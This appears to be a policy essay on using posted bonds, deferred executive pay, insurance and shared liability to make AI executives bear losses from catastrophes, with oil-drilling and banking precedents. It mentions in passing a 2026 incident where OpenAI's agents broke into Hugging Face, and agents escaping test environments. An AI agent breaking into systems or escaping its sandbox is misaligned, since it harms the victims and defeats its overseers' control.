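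Since 2009, German companies that insure their management board members have had to leave each member to bear at least 10 percent of any loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half times the member's fixed yearly salary. But executives can legally insure that share themselves, and insurers sell policies for this purpose. An effective ban on insuring executives' losses has to include policies that executives buy themselves as well as those their companies buy for them.

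### The AI incidents of 2026

Boeing's directors paid nothing towards the settlement even after 346 deaths, so the law seems unlikely to impose large personal losses for incidents that did far less harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of what happens to individuals after a near miss, because OpenAI's agents did something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, and the victim was easy to identify. Each party that might have penalized someone at OpenAI faced a different obstacle.

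| Who could act | Obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | It preferred a partnership with OpenAI to a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's shareholders | They would have to show a loss to the company and, in an oversight case, bad faith |
| Prosecutors | Hacking law generally requires intent or knowledge, which the AI Agent Accountability Act would partly change |
| OpenAI itself | None, if its pay contracts allow cuts for safety failures |

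Florida's lawsuit against Sam Altman concerns the safety and advertising of OpenAI's products in general, and none of its reported demands is for money from him personally.

OpenAI could therefore have penalized its staff more easily than anyone else, but outsiders are also less likely to hear about its penalties than about those imposed by others. A private company doesn't have to announce that it dismissed an engineer or cancelled part of an executive's stock, so a lack of news would be weak evidence that nobody lost anything.

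Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed breaches too, and somewhat more information about their executives should become public. Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and, now that it is listed, Anthropic must tell shareholders each year what they paid their top executives. Their reports for 2026 are due in 2027. A board that cut a bonus over a breach would normally have to explain the decision, as Microsoft's board did when it cut Satya Nadella's bonus. The reports won't cover the people who configured the test environments or approved the runs, because the rules apply only to a handful of senior executives.

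A lack of dismissals would not necessarily be a failure, since sacking people over incidents a company found in its own logs could make its next search less thorough. It would be more worrying if a company let an executive keep her full bonus after she ignored a warning that an environment was insecure.

Governments could find out which of these happened at little cost. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It could also ask them to say, without naming anyone, whether the incident led to a pay cut, a dismissal or a change of duties, and how senior the affected person was.

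## Posted bonds and what happened where they were required

After the break-in at Hugging Face, anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to penalise an individual would have had to win a case and then collect the money. With a posted bond, someone else already holds the money when the harm occurs, so the person who posted it has to argue to get it back.

The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, explains that the US Bureau of Land Management has required bonds from natural gas producers on public land since the 1920s. A company posts the bond with the agency before it drills. The agency returns the bond if the company plugs its wells and restores the site, but spends the money on the clean-up if the company goes bankrupt or walks away.

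A company can post cash, but many buy a surety bond instead. A surety is a guarantor that charges a yearly fee and promises to pay the agency up to a stated sum if the company defaults. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety can then demand the money back from the company, so it loses only what the company can't repay. That gives it a reason to check a driller's finances and safety record before signing.

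Suppose a driller with $2 million in assets needs a $10 million bond, exactly enough to cover the damage from a leak. The table shows the driller's average yearly costs if the surety can tell how likely a leak is.

| | 2 percent chance of a leak | 1 percent chance of a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driller's own assets lost | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Fee: surety's expected loss | $160,000 | $80,000 |
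| Fee: surety's expenses and profit | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $140,000 |

With the bond, halving the chance of a leak saves the driller $100,000 a year, the same amount it saves society. Without the bond, it would save the driller only $20,000, because bankruptcy would spare it the rest. So the fee can reflect the risk, up to the size of the bond. But if the surety can't see the precaution and charges every driller the same, the driller again saves only $20,000. If the leak could do $1 billion of damage, the precaution would save society $10 million a year but still save the driller only $100,000.

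### Making ignorance expensive

Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings made the best-known case for wider use of bonds in "A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management" (1990). They wanted anyone starting an activity with uncertain environmental effects to post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it could do. The authority would keep the money in an interest-bearing account and return part of it whenever the person or company showed that the worst outcome was less likely or less harmful than feared.

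The company bears the burden of proof under this scheme, so uncertainty costs it money, some of which it can recover by doing research. That would help counter the reason near-miss penalties give an executive not to search old logs. If her company had posted $10 billion before releasing an agent, and could recover $4 billion only after outside auditors had searched six months of logs, she would want the search done quickly. She would also want lenient auditors, so the authority should choose them.

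Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy replied in "Limits to Environmental Bonds" (1993) that, among other objections, a bond ties up cash. If a developer posts $10 billion and the money earns 5 percentage points less than it could elsewhere, the developer forgoes $500 million a year, however careful it is. This burden is heaviest for small companies. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes a small Wyoming producer that had to post the full amount of its bonds in cash, which left less for daily operations.

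Forfeiture can also lead to disputes, because an authority that keeps forfeited money has a reason to claim that harm occurred. A company that expects this may refuse to post the bond. Some harms are also larger than any bond a company could post. Even all of Anthropic's nearly $230 billion would cover less than a quarter of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

Shogren and his colleagues thought bonds worked best when the damage is well understood and reversible, misconduct is easy to detect, the time period is fixed and the bond is fairly small. An escape from a test environment meets most of those conditions, at least if someone checks the logs, but a trillion-dollar catastrophe meets almost none.

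### The drillers who left Texas

Until 2001, Texas let many oil and gas producers pay a small yearly fee instead of posting a bond. A law passed that year ended the exemption. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the law's effects. The law should have had a large effect on small producers, which could escape a big bill through bankruptcy, and little effect on large ones, which could already pay for their own accidents.

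The records fit that prediction. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, compares violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the law. Violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. Anything else that affected the whole industry in 2001 should have changed large drillers' violations too, so the law is the most likely cause of the drop.

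Part of the improvement came from companies closing. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. An earlier draft of the study estimated that about 6 percent of producers left the market almost immediately, and that the smallest 80 percent of those remaining cut their oil production by about 4 percent. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower thinks that drilling may have been doing more harm than good.

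The Texas bonds were small, ranging from $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with 100 or more, so much of their effect probably came from guarantors charging careless drillers more or refusing to back them. This suggests that a bond for AI could be useful even if it covered only a small part of the possible harm.

But sureties could judge drillers by a long history of leaks and violations, and no such history exists for AI catastrophes. The companies that changed were also small. A similar rule might keep a poorly funded start-up from training a dangerous model, but it would probably have little effect on the largest developers, which could post a modest bond as easily as an oil major.

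### Bonds that didn't cover the bill

Texas still has a problem with abandoned wells. Companies worth a combined total of more than $50 billion went bankrupt there in one year during the pandemic, and Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* quotes a campaigner who expected taxpayers to pay for plugging the wells they left behind. If plugging a well costs $35,000, a company's $250,000 bond covers about 7 percent of the $3.5 million needed to plug 100 abandoned wells.

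Federal oil and gas bonds were also too small. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2021), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, notes that the government had not adjusted the minimum amounts for inflation since setting them in the 1950s and 1960s. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the bonds covered about 6.5 percent of clean-up costs, even assuming a low cost of $35,000 a well.

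In 2024 the Biden administration raised the bond for a single oil and gas lease from $10,000 to $150,000, and the bond for all of a company's leases in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. The increase didn't last long enough for anyone to test its effect. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Oil And Gas Operators Cheer Delay Of Biden-Era 1,400% Bond Rate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration delayed it. In June 2026 the Interior Department proposed returning the statewide bond to $25,000, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*.

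Most of the political pressure is to keep bonds low, because drillers pay for them every year, while taxpayers notice a missing bond only after a bankruptcy. An AI bond would face the same pressure. A fixed dollar amount would also become inadequate much faster for AI than for drilling, because the harm a model can do may grow a great deal within a few years.

Companies can also pass their obligations to someone who won't meet them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American producers often sell wells that bring in little revenue, especially to companies with little revenue. The wells produce about as much as similar ones, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes one such buyer, Remnant, whose managers moved assets and liabilities between companies they ran. Remnant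 went bankrupt within four years, leaving 401 wells across New Mexico. An AI developer could similarly transfer an ageing model to a thinly funded affiliate, unless the bond stayed with whoever trained it.

A 1977 law let states accept a coal company's own promise to restore the land, called a "self-bond", in place of an outside guarantee if the company passed a test of its finances. Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion in self-bonds between them. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and settled for a priority claim to $61 million during the bankruptcy. The companies later replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees, which spared the public the worst losses, but for months the states had relied on promises from bankrupt companies. In *As Fracking Companies Face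 Bankruptcy, US Regulators Enable Firms to Duck Cleanup* (2019), DeSmog expected failing shale companies to try to shed their environmental obligations as coal companies had.

Anthropic would easily pass a financial test today. But a self-bond is worth least after a disaster that ruins the company, which is when the victims would need it.

### Bankers' pay as a bond

In October 2014 William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a bond funded by bankers' own pay. Banks had been paying enormous fines for misconduct, and the money came from shareholders, many of whom had bought their shares after the misconduct ended. Dudley suggested that banks defer much of the pay of senior managers and other important risk-takers for about a decade and hold it as debt instead of shares. If the bank received a large fine, much of it would come out of this deferred pay, which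 would act as a performance bond for the whole group.

The plan resembles malus, but nobody would have to prove which manager was at fault. Dudley hoped this would make colleagues watch one another and report problems early. He also suggested that if a fine used up the pool, the bank should refill it by deferring a larger part of everyone's future pay.

Suppose an AI developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue adopted Dudley's plan and deferred $10 million in pay for each of its 200 most senior people, creating a $2 billion pool. The largest possible European fine, $1.5 billion, would take $7.5 million from each of them. That is 50 times the $150,000 that a head of research who owned 0.01 percent of the company would lose if shareholders paid the fine instead.

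But SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would cost each of the 200 people only $5,000. Dudley could rely on fines because regulators were already imposing huge ones on banks. An AI version would need either much larger fines or a fixed schedule of forfeitures, such as a quarter of the pool whenever an agent escapes its test environment.

No bank is known to have adopted the whole plan, but Credit Suisse came close by paying some bonuses in a form of debt that would lose its value if the bank got into serious trouble. When the bank collapsed in 2023, the Swiss regulator wrote off its riskiest bonds, which wiped out about $400 million of these bonuses, and many employees went to court. The bonuses did not prevent the collapse, and many of the people who lost them had no power to stop it. The lawsuits also suggest that people will still dispute who deserves to lose the money even when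 it is held in advance.

### What an AI executive would have to post

A founder who owns 1.3 percent of a company receives 1.3 percent of whatever a rushed release adds to its value. If he also stood to lose 1.3 percent of a $50 billion harm, or $650 million, he would weigh the gain properly against the harm even if victims could recover nothing from the company. Each person's bond would have to equal their stake multiplied by the ratio of the harm to the company's value. The table applies this rule to the manager in the earlier example, whose company is worth $1 billion, and to two Anthropic executives at the offer price.

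| | Stake | Bond for a $50 billion harm | Bond for a $1 trillion harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager of the $1 billion company | $10 million | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Krishna Rao | About $1.1 billion | $37 million | $730 million |
| Dario Amodei | About $20 billion | $650 million | $13 billion |

This standard is lower than pricing the risk in full, because a precaution that took up an executive's own time would still be worth too little to her. It also assumes that she would certainly forfeit the bond after a catastrophe. If the chance of forfeiture were one in two, every figure would double.

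Each executive at a company as valuable as Anthropic could manage a bond for the $50 billion harm, because she would post about 3 percent of her stake. The manager of the $1 billion company would have to post 50 times the value of her stake. Bonds are therefore much more practical for rich founders of huge companies than for managers of small ones, although in Texas they had more effect on small companies.

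The bond would have to be in cash or government debt, because a catastrophe could make the developer's shares worthless. Even with the $280 million from the offering, Amodei would have to sell about 4.5 million more shares at the offer price to post $650 million, and the lock-up prevents that for now. Rao has less ready money. Financial Express reports that he directly holds only 153,960 shares, worth about $13 million at the offer price, and that almost all the rest of his stake is in options. Bonds covering a trillion-dollar harm would require everyone to sell two-thirds of their stake, and the share price would fall sharply if they all tried.

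An executive without enough cash could pay a surety to back the bond. At a fee of 2 percent a year, Rao's $37 million bond would cost $740,000 a year, more than his 2025 salary. He would almost certainly ask Anthropic to pay. If Anthropic gave him a fixed raise to cover the fee, he would still have a reason to lower it by being careful, but he would lose that reason if Anthropic paid whatever the surety charged.

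The executive risks more than the fee, because a surety that pays out can demand the money back. If she alone promised to repay it, she would bear the loss up to the amount she could pay. If her employer also signed the promise, the surety would probably pursue the employer, which has more money. A rule for personal bonds would therefore have to ban employers from co-signing and ban anyone from reimbursing an executive for a forfeited bond.

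Sureties also protect themselves by asking for collateral. World Oil reports that a group of sureties sought an extra $250 million from W&T Offshore, a Texas oil company, which accused them of colluding and asked a federal judge to intervene. A surety might likewise demand an AI executive's house or savings as collateral after a near miss. That would put her own assets at risk, but it could also encourage her to hide the near miss.

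### Making the company pay instead

One advantage of a bond over money that a company merely owns is that other creditors can't take it. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic has contracted to spend more than $600 billion on computing, and that it must pay some of this whether or not it uses the computers. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, the victims could have to compete with cloud providers for what was left.

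Compulsory insurance would also set money aside for victims, but insurers may be unwilling to sell enough of it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Its insurance has already failed to cover a smaller loss in full, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Other businesses are losing cover too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for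 general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. A law that immediately required $50 billion of cover could therefore effectively ban any developer that couldn't insure itself.

Trout is more hopeful because nuclear power once posed a similar problem. American insurers pooled their money to cover reactors and sent specialist engineers to inspect them. The plants' owners also set up a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. When one utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent those warnings to the board and the regulator, which led to both executives' dismissal. Insurance can thus lead to inspections that get careless executives dismissed, but the company pays the premiums.

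In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds. Outside investors would put money into a separate legal entity and lose some or all of it if a defined AI disaster occurred. The developer would pay them about 10 to 14 percent of that money each year, and more if it scored poorly on an independent safety index. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, at most half of SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The payments would hardly affect a founder. If a poor score added 4 percentage points to the annual rate on $100 million of cover, Anthropic would pay an extra $4 million a year, and Amodei's share of that would be about $52,000. Scores would have more effect if a board also tied executives' bonuses to them.

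Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when the developer responsible for a catastrophe can't pay for all the harm, the other developers pay the rest. US nuclear law already has a similar rule, which can collect about $16 billion for one accident, mostly from the owners of other reactors. Suppose a rival did $500 billion of harm and could pay $200 billion, and Anthropic owed 30 percent of the rest. Anthropic would pay $90 billion, and Amodei's stake would lose about $1.2 billion in value because of another company's model. The prospect of that loss would give him a strong reason to press rivals to be careful, which none of the other tools does. A founder who had sold his shares would lose nothing, however, and so would lack that reason. Friedman also suggests estimating each company's riskiness from inputs such as its computing power, the size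 of its models and its AI revenue. Those mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing might owe just as much.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, under which victims could recover all their losses from any developer that had contributed to a model, without proving carelessness. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered copies. The institute's summary lists only developers as liable, but the bill also covers their day-to-day managers. It is therefore the only one of these four proposals that would directly reach an executive's own savings. But her employer could apparently still reimburse her, and she might spend the money or give it away before a court ruled against her, which a bond would prevent.
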